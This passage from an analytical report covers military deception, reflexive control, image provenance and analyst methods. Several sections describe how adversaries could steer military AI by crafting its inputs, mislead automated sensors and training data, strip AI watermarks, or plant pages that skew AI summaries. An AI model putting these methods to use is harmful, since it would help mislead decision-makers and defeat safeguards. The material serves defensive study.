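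Published product details are of limited use to a deceiver. In *Battlefield informatization*, an undated Russian article whose newest references are from 2023, Tikhanychev points out that developers of military software often build on a ready-made model from a short list. An adversary could study a copy of the same model, but the copy would not contain the customer's thresholds, data feeds or instructions. A wrong guess about the model could also greatly reduce the chance of success, since attack success rates in the tests of search agents described earlier ranged from zero to 31%, depending on the model. Secret settings are therefore a real obstacle, though spying or visible reactions can reveal some of them.

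A deceiver benefits when the opponent has to act quickly, before contrary evidence arrives. Major General M. D. Ionov, another Russian theorist in Thomas's account, listed changing the opponent's decision time among his four methods. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether a radar return is a decoy. A reserve brigade takes much longer to move, so a commander who receives a better satellite image in the meantime can still recall the brigade.

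People are not reliably good at doubting, so a loss of human doubt matters less than it otherwise would. In 2002, American analysts had images of a wall that contradicted Curveball's story, but they explained the wall away. Human review still adds a step that the deceiver has to predict. In the flight example, a commander who distrusts the software might keep the reserve where it is even though the deceiver triggered the false alert as planned.

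More sensors make a false picture harder to maintain. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), a deceiver can't mitigate all the "competing observables", the signs that contradict the deceiver's story. The article uses Ukraine's 2024 attack on Russia's Kursk region to show how deception can succeed on an increasingly visible battlefield. It can succeed partly because sensors can show where troops are, but not where their commander intends to attack first.

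A deceiver's most serious obstacle is probably the lack of feedback. The deceiver can often see that the opponent moved, but seldom which signal caused the move, so even after a success it may not know which part of the deception to repeat. Outsiders who study real operations face the same difficulty.

### Kherson and Kharkiv, 2022

In 2022 Ukraine openly discussed a coming offensive in the southern region of Kherson, which it began on 29 August. In early September it also attacked in the north-eastern region of Kharkiv, where it found a weak spot in the Russian defences and retook more than 1,000 square miles by 11 September. Mitchell (2024) argues in *Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT* that the publicity about Kherson was a deception meant to draw Russia's best troops away from Kharkiv. The cover story was that Ukraine would attack Kherson first and with its main strength, to cut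 the land route between Russia and Crimea, which Russia already feared losing.

Mitchell counted news stories and social media posts that mentioned both Kherson and a counter-offensive, and compared the totals with reported Russian troop movements:

| Month in 2022 | English items | Russian items | Reported Russian movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 91 | 79 | None listed |
| May | 1,292 | 292 | None listed |
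| June | 1,697 | 276 | 1st Guards Tank Army and parts of the 20th Combined Arms Army start moving from Kharkiv to Kherson |
| July | 6,749 | 1,097 | Parts of the 20th Combined Arms Army continue to move |
| August | 7,101 | 1,668 | Two airborne divisions and a special forces unit are also in or moving to Kherson |

Reposts and duplicates made up 73% of the English items. Mitchell suggests that repetition made the story more believable, an effect psychologists have found in experiments. Soldiers might also have read the story on their phones and put it in their own reports, where it would have looked like separate intelligence. That would be circular reporting, but the study has no Russian reports that could show whether it happened.

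The timing is only partly consistent with the idea that publicity caused the movements. Russian units began to leave Kharkiv in June, before both counts roughly quadrupled in July. Of the two rises, only the smaller one in May could have influenced the first movements. The redeployment itself probably led to some of the later stories.

The counts don't separate planted stories from honest reporting. Ukraine did attack in Kherson, and retook its main city that November, so Russia had good reason to reinforce the region anyway. Even if the publicity raised the chance of reinforcement from 70% to 90%, it would have made the difference in only 20 of every 90 cases in which Russia moved troops, or 22%. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the Russian command has the evidence to estimate the real ones.

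Mitchell acknowledges that the open-source data can't establish cause and effect, and that doing so would require the intelligence reports behind the Russian orders, but considers it reasonable to assume that the deception worked. That is plausible for the operation as a whole, which also included a real attack and leaflets telling residents of Kherson to keep away from Russian positions. The contribution of the posts and news stories is unknown. Mitchell also presents no evidence that Russian software processed them, so this is at most a case of steering human commanders.

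### Military writing on deceiving automated sensors

Russian authors have discussed machines as targets for decades. In 1995 Leonenko wrote that armies now had to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. Tikhanychev goes further and proposes controlling an enemy's decisions through the data its AI receives. Planners would treat the enemy's software as a "black box", start from the decision they want and work back to the inputs that would produce it.

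Tikhanychev admits that the formal problem described above is very difficult to solve in practice, because planners would have to express a real battle in mathematical terms despite uncertain data. The article is a research proposal by a manager at a technology company, and Tikhanychev describes the task as newly formulated. Tikhanychev also warns defenders that confirming a report through several independent sources may fail against carefully designed distortions.

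*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) describes a 2015 Russian article by Kazakov and Kirishin that recommends special units to study opponents and prepare "information packets" for them. These packets would hide a real situation or describe a false one. The proposal isn't evidence that Russia created such units.

According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (2025), Chinese writing puts more emphasis on disrupting an opponent. Chinese military scholars expect future wars to depend on "supremacy of intelligence", meaning better algorithms and data than the opponent's, combined with interference in the thinking of its human decision-makers. They also describe paralysing an enemy's network by striking command posts and radars or disturbing the flow of information, which is closer to jamming than to choosing a decision for the enemy. Russian writers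 covered in the same study expect AI to help manipulate opponents, but also predict that the most advanced military robots will resist manipulation.

Simpson gives the clearest description of how to deceive automated sensing, in an article that presents a personal view and not Australian policy. He suggests staying below alert thresholds, creating false routines, and encouraging an enemy to train its software on the wrong assumptions. Real data on a future war don't exist, so developers have to use simulations based on what they believe about their opponent. A false belief about Australian plans could therefore become part of the software before the war begins.

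Simpson's main aim is to make the enemy lose trust in its own system, which one successful deception might achieve. This aim conflicts with reflexive control, because an enemy that no longer trusts its software will decide more slowly but will also stop responding to the false alerts a deceiver could use to steer it.

### Claims made after the event

Writers often identify reflexive control in hindsight, by fitting parts of an operation to the theory. Jelmar de Kievit does this for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, using 11 methods listed by the Russian officer S. A. Komov and adding a twelfth, "disruption". The examples include President Putin's essay on Russian and Ukrainian unity, a cyberattack on a satellite network and the jamming of air defences. De Kievit reports that some attempts failed, since Ukrainians did not welcome Russian troops and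 their army had more volunteers than weapons.

Reflexive control theory is hard to prove wrong because it covers propaganda, cyberattacks and jamming, and because an opponent who doesn't do what Russia wanted can be counted as a failed attempt. Reporting those failures is still better than listing only successes. Thomas's 2019 report lists some 20 uses, from arms negotiations to a malicious email, and advises analysts to "always" consider the possibility of reflexive control when they examine Russian operations. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that Russia used the method in a particular case.

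Mitrakiev and Dimitrov write that reflexive control has continued to "evade rigorous academic analysis". *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes claims about the strategic effects of Russian interference as largely "informed speculation" without a credible framework to test them, and considers whether reflexive control could provide one. Reflexive control would then have to make predictions that could fail. Investigators would need a plan written before the event that states the intended decision, and records showing that the opponent received the signal and changed its decision because of it. The 1993 Moscow story lacks such records, and the parliamentary leaders might have sent the crowd to the television station anyway.

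By that standard, there is no confirmed public case of anyone steering a military AI system into a chosen decision. Tikhanychev thought it too early to judge whether recent conflicts showed signs of it. As with fake satellite images, secrecy makes the lack of known cases weak evidence that none has occurred.

In the nearest military examples, sensors were involved but people made the decisions. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav decoys fooled NATO's sensors, and NATO attacked fake targets. In 2022, according to de Kievit, Russian aerial decoys drew fire from Ukrainian air defences, which exposed their positions to Russian aircraft. The 2022 case fits the narrow definition well because the decoys were meant to produce a particular response, but de Kievit doesn't show that AI chose to fire.

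Tikhanychev notes that protesters in the United States stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on the cars' hoods. This civilian case comes closer to steering a machine directly. The protesters knew which signal would make the software stop the car, and they could see at once whether it had worked.

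## Proving where open-source military evidence came from

An intelligence agency is harder to mislead if it can tell who supplied each signal and whether anyone has changed it since. The record of this is called the signal's provenance. People expect provenance to establish more than it can, because they often treat four separate questions as one.

An analyst with a picture of tanks at a railway station has four things to check: whether the file is unchanged since someone sent it, who made it, whether it shows that station on that day, and whether the claim the analyst draws from it is true, for example that a brigade is gathering for an attack. The picture could pass the first three checks and fail the last, because the tanks might be on their way to a repair depot.

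| Question | Main tools | What the tools can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged? | Hash, trusted timestamp | Whether it was false from the start |
| Who made it? | Signature, Content Credentials, AI watermark | Whether the maker is honest |
| Does it show the claimed place and time? | Geolocation, dated satellite images, search for earlier copies | Whether someone inserted an object into a real scene |
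| Is the claim drawn from it true? | Independent sources, other sensors, expert knowledge | Anything that all of these sources missed |

### Hashes, timestamps and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but even the smallest change produces one that looks unrelated. For example, the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash.

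An investigator who downloads a video can record its hash immediately. If the stored copy has the same hash years later, nobody has changed it since the download. The video may already have been fake when the investigator downloaded it, and the check fails if a forger can replace both the stored copy and the recorded hash. The hash also changes when a messaging app recompresses the video, even though viewers would notice no difference.

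A trusted timestamp adds a date that the investigator doesn't control. The investigator's software sends the hash, without the file, to a timestamping service. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. The file must have existed by then, but it may be much older, so timestamps are better at disproving a claim than at proving one. For example, a video said to show bombed Iranian nuclear sites was online days before the raid. A timestamp from 18 June 2025 would have shown that the video was made before the raid.

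A digital signature, the method proposed for ship and aircraft broadcasts, can also connect a file to a key. The signer's software hashes the file and computes a signature from the hash with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The recipient's software hashes the file again and uses the matching public key to check whether the signature fits. The check fails if anyone has changed the file since it was signed or signed it with a different private key. A certificate from a company the recipient trusts identifies the public key's owner. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the file, and that person could have stolen the key or could be an honest photographer whose caption is wrong.

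### Content Credentials

Content Credentials use hashes and signatures to record a picture's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021, maintains the standard.

When a compatible camera takes a photo, it hashes the image and puts the hash in a manifest, a record that can also include the camera model and the time. The camera signs the manifest and attaches it to the file. If an editor crops the picture in compatible software, the image's hash changes, so the software adds a second manifest. This manifest contains the new hash, records the crop, refers to the first manifest and has its own signature. A viewer can check both signatures and trace the picture's history back to the camera. If someone alters the picture in ordinary software but leaves the old manifest attached, the picture's hash no longer matches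 the one in the manifest.

Removing a manifest is much easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many platforms strip it from uploads, as Paul Melcher points out in Kaptur, a site about the image industry. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the video's description. Some companies keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and put an invisible watermark in the picture so that software can find the manifest if it is stripped from the file. That works only while the watermark survives and someone maintains the database.

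Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to every photo from their standard camera app. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) still described adoption as limited.

Signing cameras can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates for the Z6III after a photographer showed how to make the camera sign an image it had not taken. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photo of a staged scene.

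### What an AI watermark shows

Google's SynthID marks AI-generated pictures by changing their pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. The pattern is in the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a C2PA manifest. By November 2025, Google had watermarked more than 20 billion items with SynthID.

A positive result is strong evidence that Google's tools made or edited the picture. According to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the detector found that Google AI had generated "all or part" of the *Tehran Times* image of a destroyed radar. A genuine photo could also test positive if an editor had used the same tools to brighten it. An adversary could edit a genuine photo this way on purpose, then point to the watermark as proof that the photo was fake.

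A picture with no detectable SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated, because it may come from another company's generator or may have lost its watermark. In a 2025 test by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, their program UnMarker removed 79% of SynthID watermarks, a figure that Google disputed.

Suppose an analyst receives 100 genuine pictures and 100 fakes. Google's tools made 30 of the fakes, and the watermark detector flags 90% of those, or 27. The other 73 fakes pass, along with all 100 genuine pictures. A picture with a negative result therefore still has a 42% chance of being fake (73/173), compared with 50% before the test. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any watermark that covers only a minority of fakes.

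### How the SalamPix pictures lost their origin

The origin of a picture can be lost even when only professional suppliers handle it. Abaca Press passed the pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, to the databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* names ten affected German outlets, including *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit*, *Stern* and Deutsche Welle.

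Recipients trusted their suppliers partly because they couldn't check every picture. According to Melcher, the Dutch agency ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies. Checking each one for a minute would take 125 eight-hour shifts a day. Under German case law, an "agency privilege" also lets publishers rely on reputable news agencies unless they have concrete reasons for doubt.

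The labels on some pictures didn't show that they came from a Revolutionary Guards platform. The credit under one suspect picture, of an Iranian aircraft carrier, named SalamPix, Abaca Press and Picture Alliance. An editor couldn't tell from the credit where SalamPix had found the picture.

After the Belgian agency Belga warned ANP, ANP blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures in early March 2026, and other agencies used "kill notices" to tell customers to remove them. The forensics company Neuramancer examined five suspicious pictures for *Der Spiegel*. It classed three as likely AI-generated, found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth, and found nothing wrong with the fifth, which showed Iranian schoolgirls. ANP's block therefore probably removed some genuine pictures.

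Propaganda by the Guards doesn't explain everything that SalamPix supplied. DW, which had used SalamPix pictures itself, found that an image supposedly showing Iranian security forces shooting at protesters in January 2026 was AI-generated. The Guards had little reason to spread such an image. DW also found typical AI errors in a protest picture from 2022. Carelessness or a desire to make money could explain these images, and Abaca's chief executive acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work.

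anlen and Alimardani suggest requiring basic content credentials at photo agencies. In this case, the requirement would have helped only if the credentials began at the camera. If SalamPix had signed the pictures when it received them, every later recipient would have seen a valid signature from SalamPix and still known nothing about the Guards' platform.

The problem extends beyond one supplier. Melcher cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, in which 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. An intelligence agency also needs a way, such as an origin graph, to act on kill notices.

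### The Berkeley Protocol

Investigators who may have to defend their evidence in court need to document their own work as well as the file. The UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 to set common standards for this.

Under the protocol, investigators first identify material through planned searches and monitoring. They record how they searched so others can see what they might have missed. Before collecting an item, they consider whether it is relevant, whether it seems reliable, whether it is likely to disappear, and whether collecting it could endanger anyone.

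To collect a post, investigators save its web address, the page's code, an image of the full page and any attached media. They also record who collected it and when, and compute a hash. They keep one copy unedited, analyze another, and log everyone who handles the evidence.

Investigators verify an item in three steps. They examine the source, including whether the account produced the material, then the file's technical data, and then whether the content fits the claimed place, time and event. They combine the item with other evidence only after these checks, and then reach a conclusion.

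Dekens warns in *Evidence Poisoning* that an archive link can make a false page seem permanent and legitimate. The archive shows only that the page existed, so an analyst still has to verify the material on it.

### True evidence dismissed as fake: Minab

After the school strike in Minab on 28 February 2026, people made the opposite error and rejected genuine evidence. DW confirmed that a video of the attack was genuine after users claimed it came from Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok had wrongly linked it to a 2014 attack there.

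Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, although later checks confirmed it was real. Alt News used Google Maps to match burial photos from the Iranian embassy in India to Minab's cemetery. Human Rights Watch (2026) found separate evidence in satellite images, which showed workers preparing the ground on 1 March and rows of new graves by 4 March.

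A fake burial image also circulated. Full Fact found that it didn't match the pictures from Iranian state media, and that the account behind the earliest copy had described it as AI-generated. Exposing the fake was useful, but it didn't show that the real photographs were false.

The Associated Press handled another picture of the graves well. AP stated in the caption that the Iranian government's foreign media department had released the picture and that AP had distributed it without changes (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). Readers could see that the source had an interest in the story, and AP did not treat that interest as proof of forgery.

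Some people invented technical evidence against other genuine pictures from the war. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, an X user posted "heatmaps" as proof that Erfan Kouchari's photographs were AI-generated. Specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps looked fabricated. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position. Abaca, which had passed on the SalamPix fakes, also distributed these genuine photographs, so accepting or rejecting everything from Abaca would have been wrong.

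Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side, but wrote that even the raw files would not convince the accusers. Content Credentials could have documented the same edits for newsrooms, but would probably have done little to persuade people who had already decided that a photographer working for Iranian state-affiliated media must be lying.

In another case, an account ran a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post and used the result to claim that a *New York Times* photograph was fabricated. The test had measured the screenshot's compression and couldn't show whether the original was authentic. The thread drew over 600,000 views.

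### What the Minab evidence can support

Human Rights Watch verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath of the strike, plus four from funerals, and examined about 40 public satellite images from the previous 25 years. The school was intact at 10:23 a.m. on the day of the strike, and the first video of the attack appeared at 11:47. This evidence establishes where the strike happened and places it within an 84-minute window, but it doesn't establish who fired.

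The most important evidence on that question was a video from Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency. According to PolitiFact, it shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting an area next to the school. Bellingcat first worked out the location, and NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) confirmed it, partly from a sign at a clinic entrance. NPR also reasoned that AI videos of the war seldom contained details of a specific place unless it was well known. That argument does not rule out fakes like the Russian flag videos, whose makers start with genuine footage of a village.

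Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Amnesty International USA used photographs of munition remnants, satellite imagery and interviews to conclude that a Tomahawk had hit the school. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials who said the US military's own preliminary inquiry had found American forces responsible. President Trump still said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official said in July that the investigation was continuing.

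The number of deaths is less certain than the strike itself. Human Rights Watch found 82 names of people reported killed, but could not independently verify the official toll, which stood at 168 on 4 March and later rose above 175. A database should therefore store the strike and the death toll as separate claims, each with its own evidence. A single "verified" label for both would make the toll look better supported than it is, and if the toll later proved wrong, people could use the error to dismiss the evidence for the strike.

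### Citation rules, courts and commanders

American intelligence agencies have rules that help readers trace a claim to its source. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires citations to include the date the information was posted online or, if that is unknown, the date it was accessed. Citations must also include the information's classification and a source descriptor, which identifies the kind of source.

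A separate standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial information. ODNI first issued it in 2017 and signed the current version on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it also covers commercial services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, the standard explains how to cite a social media post, document the use of an AI tool, and handle information that a data vendor has combined and repackaged. Such repackaging is one of the main ways that copies lose their link to the original source. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, ODNI's executive for open-source intelligence, called the standard the first of several necessary updates.

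Both documents apply to "disseminated analytic products", meaning finished reports that an agency sends out. A detection on Maven's map or an entry in a target list may not count as such a product, even though a commander could act on it sooner than on any report. ODNI's open-source strategy comes closer to covering such records because it calls for common data tags and a central catalogue of public and commercial data.

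A criminal court has more time to check evidence, but it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can question who collected a video and who has had access to it since. Courts can still use material from strangers' accounts. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on videos of killings posted on social media.

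A commander with minutes to decide can't wait for that process, but needs to know which checks are complete and what harm a mistake would do. An unsigned post may justify sending a drone to look at a station, but it can't justify a strike, which can't be undone. Software can check hashes, signatures and watermarks in seconds, while geolocation may take hours. Human Rights Watch published its findings on Minab a week after the strike there.

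Investigators can do the slow work of checking fixed sites years in advance. Satellite images showed that a wall separated the Minab school from the naval compound by September 2016, and that the school's courtyard had a football pitch by August 2017. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter from senators citing reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed. If those reports are correct, the information existed almost seven years before the strike. The map entry needed the date it was last checked and a link to the analyst's note. Hashing the evidence behind a decision takes almost no time, so armed forces can also preserve it for a later inquiry without delaying the commander.

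### Witnesses who can't sign

Provenance rules could favour states and companies over ordinary witnesses, because states and companies can buy cameras that digitally sign their footage and can publish under their own names. A witness may have an old phone, may need to send a video through an app that strips its metadata, and may face prison if the file reveals who took it. Amnesty withheld the real name of a Minab resident for safety. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses because Iran's internet shutdown had cut traffic by 98%.

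The danger grows as credentials become common. Suppose 5% of genuine pictures have Content Credentials and 1% of fakes do. The absence of credentials then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so a picture without them goes from a 50% chance of being genuine to a 49% chance. If adoption among genuine pictures rises to 90%, the ratio falls to 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, and the same picture's chance falls from 50% to 9%.

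That second figure would be right for an average picture but wrong for one from a country where almost no witness can safely use credentials. The analyst should compare the picture with others from witnesses in the same position. If only 5% of genuine pictures from that group have credentials, their absence still means almost nothing. Melcher adds that a rule accepting only credentialed images would discard all historical images from older cameras.

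A state's signature doesn't guarantee truth either. Iran's government released genuine pictures of graves, and Russia's Defence Ministry circulated an apparently AI-altered video of Dobropillya. Both could have attached valid signatures, which would have helped show whom to hold responsible for each file but not whether it was genuine.

Credentials don't have to name a person. A device can sign a photo without naming its owner, and C2PA lets later editors remove some details, such as a location. But the certificate or the picture itself may still identify the witness.

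A human rights organisation can instead receive the file, verify the witness privately and vouch for the material under its own name. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, lets people record footage anonymously. It hashes the footage, stores the time and place, and sends a copy to a protected archive. A military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used photographs from the app in a 2018 case in which it convicted two militia leaders. Witnesses and judges have to trust the organisation, and any list it keeps of witnesses' names becomes a target for the accused state.

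## How analysts can detect deception when software assists them

Provenance checks can identify who sent a report, but someone still has to judge whether the report is part of a deception. The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst lists every plausible explanation and looks for evidence against each one. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote in *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”* (2007) that he had developed it more than 20 years earlier as a tool for analysing deception. American and British agencies now teach it for all kinds of questions.

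The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Each cell gets a rating from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, adds up only the negative ratings, and ranks first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence and lists future observations that would change it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues because it leaves a record of how the analyst reached the judgment.

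A deceiver can exploit the step in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) where analysts rate the evidence. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) point out that ACH doesn't prompt analysts to ask how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. They imagine analysts detecting krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concluding that it is enriching uranium. (Krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, not enrichment, but the logic is the same.) Companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose analysts would detect it in 90% of countries with a secret programme and 30% of those without one. If they started with a 10% chance that this country had a programme, detecting the gas should raise that estimate only to 25%. A country that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also release krypton on purpose. Stech and Elsässer therefore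 add deception to the list of hypotheses and ask how likely the evidence is if each hypothesis is true and if it is false.

### An invented naval build-up

Suppose an AI summary reports that a country is massing landing ships at a port opposite a disputed island. Its 14 citations include a video of army lorries near the port and ship-tracking data that show nine landing ships converging on it. A commander wants to know whether to move patrol ships there.

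The country could be preparing an attack, holding an exercise, or staging a build-up to draw the patrol ships away from another stretch of coast. The tracking data could also be wrong without anyone trying to fool an analyst, for example because of satellite navigation interference. Stech and Elsässer make a similar distinction between "local" deception, such as a broken sensor or one dishonest agent, and "global" deception by the adversary. The two can look identical in a single report, but only coordinated deception is likely to produce a consistent pattern across many sources.

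Four checklists help the analyst decide how seriously to take the staged build-up. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to a handbook by Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst.

MOM stands for motive, opportunity and means. This country would gain if the patrol ships moved, ship-tracking services can be fed false data, and false tracks take few resources to produce. But most serious adversaries have a motive and the means to deceive nearly all the time, so this checklist does little to help analysts judge whether deception is happening in a particular week. POP, or past opposition practices, is more useful if the record is specific. A navy that faked tracks before two of its last five exercises deserves more suspicion than one with a general reputation for trickery.

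For MOSES (manipulability of sources), the analyst asks who could have written or altered each item. Anyone can post a video of lorries, but this country would find it hard to alter a radar image that the agency received directly from a satellite operator. The same question applies to the AI summary, because a planted page may have influenced it.

In EVE, the evaluation of evidence, the analyst examines the items themselves, checking which receivers picked up the ships and whether the weather in the video matches its date. The analyst also traces the 14 citations to only two origins, one tracking feed and one video. The other citations are news stories and posts that repeat them.

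The analyst then fills in a table with the chance of each observation under each hypothesis, as Stech and Elsässer recommend, and orders a radar image to test it. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Attack | Exercise | Staged build-up | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks show nine landing ships heading for the port | 40% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Video shows army lorries near the port | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
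| No sign of extra fuel deliveries | 10% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Radar image shows two large ships in port, not nine | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The first figure for an attack is low because an attacker would probably switch off the ships' transmitters. Suppose the analyst starts with a 75% chance of an exercise, 10% each for a staged build-up and faulty data, and 5% for an attack. If the observations are independent, the chance of an exercise is still 75% after the first three rows, while the chance of a staged build-up rises to 22%. The radar image then raises the chance of a staged build-up to 78% and lowers that of an exercise to 14%. The final chances of faulty data and an attack are 7% and 0.1%.

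The video hardly helps distinguish the hypotheses, because it is equally likely under three of the four. The most useful rows in the table record things that should have been there but weren't. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that including such negative evidence improved a model's performance. But the table covers only this port, and a staged build-up here could be cover for a real attack elsewhere.

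### Tests of competing hypotheses

Heuer's chapter calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) a "surprisingly effective, proven process". An early comparison, a 2000 paper by Robert Folker of the US Air Force, found that the method had significant advantages over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

Later, more careful tests have been much less favourable. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had half a day of ACH training and used the method, while analysts in the other used whatever approach they preferred. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population.

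Nine of the 25 analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) picked the most likely tribe (36%), compared with eight of the 24 in the other group (33%). Guessing would give 25%. Only five analysts in the ACH group followed the method's central rule of counting only the inconsistent evidence. Only three in the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 in the other group, probably because ACH has no step for starting probabilities.

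Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without. ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the facts' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribe.

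The scoring rule may be part of the reason. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis scores −2 because one item of evidence strongly contradicts it, even though four others strongly support it. A rival hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1 and ranks higher. A deceiver could exploit this by planting one item that seems to contradict the true hypothesis.

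Other studies have mostly agreed, although many were small. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people with no experience of analysis. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to the problem of deception, and again found no advantage for ACH.

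Heuer defends analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on the grounds that it makes analysts search more widely. In 1998, American agencies failed to foresee India's nuclear test. They had spotted preparations for a test in 1995–96, and American pressure had stopped it, so India had good reason to hide the next one. Heuer argues that an analyst using ACH would have listed "India is planning a test and concealing it" as a hypothesis and found it hard to refute. He also reports that many CIA users valued the ACH table mainly for showing where they disagreed with colleagues. Mandel and colleagues cite a favourable 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart but reject its conclusion because the studies behind it were weak and their results mixed.

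The tribe experiment is not a full answer to Heuer. The analysts received all four hypotheses and were told that a truth serum had made the man's answers accurate, so nobody had to think of deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their argument is convincing for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of a missing hypothesis, which the experiment hardly tested. Heuer's case is also weak, since it rests on hindsight and users' opinions. The sensible compromise is to use the table to list explanations and find the observations that separate them, then combine the evidence with probabilities instead of counting minus signs.

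A simple statistical correction worked better than the training. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging groups of three gave most of the benefit. Random answers also improved when averaged, so much of this gain came from cancelling out extreme numbers. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts. In AI-assisted work, averaging three analysts' answers would reduce error less if all three had read the same misleading summary.

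### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough. People may miss something because the software didn't flag it, or follow its recommendation despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reported both errors in a simulated flight task. When an otherwise reliable aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid.

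Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected the results. The participants were members of the public, so the study doesn't give an error rate for trained analysts, but it suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could make its users trust it too much.

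People benefit from advice only if they can tell when to follow it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

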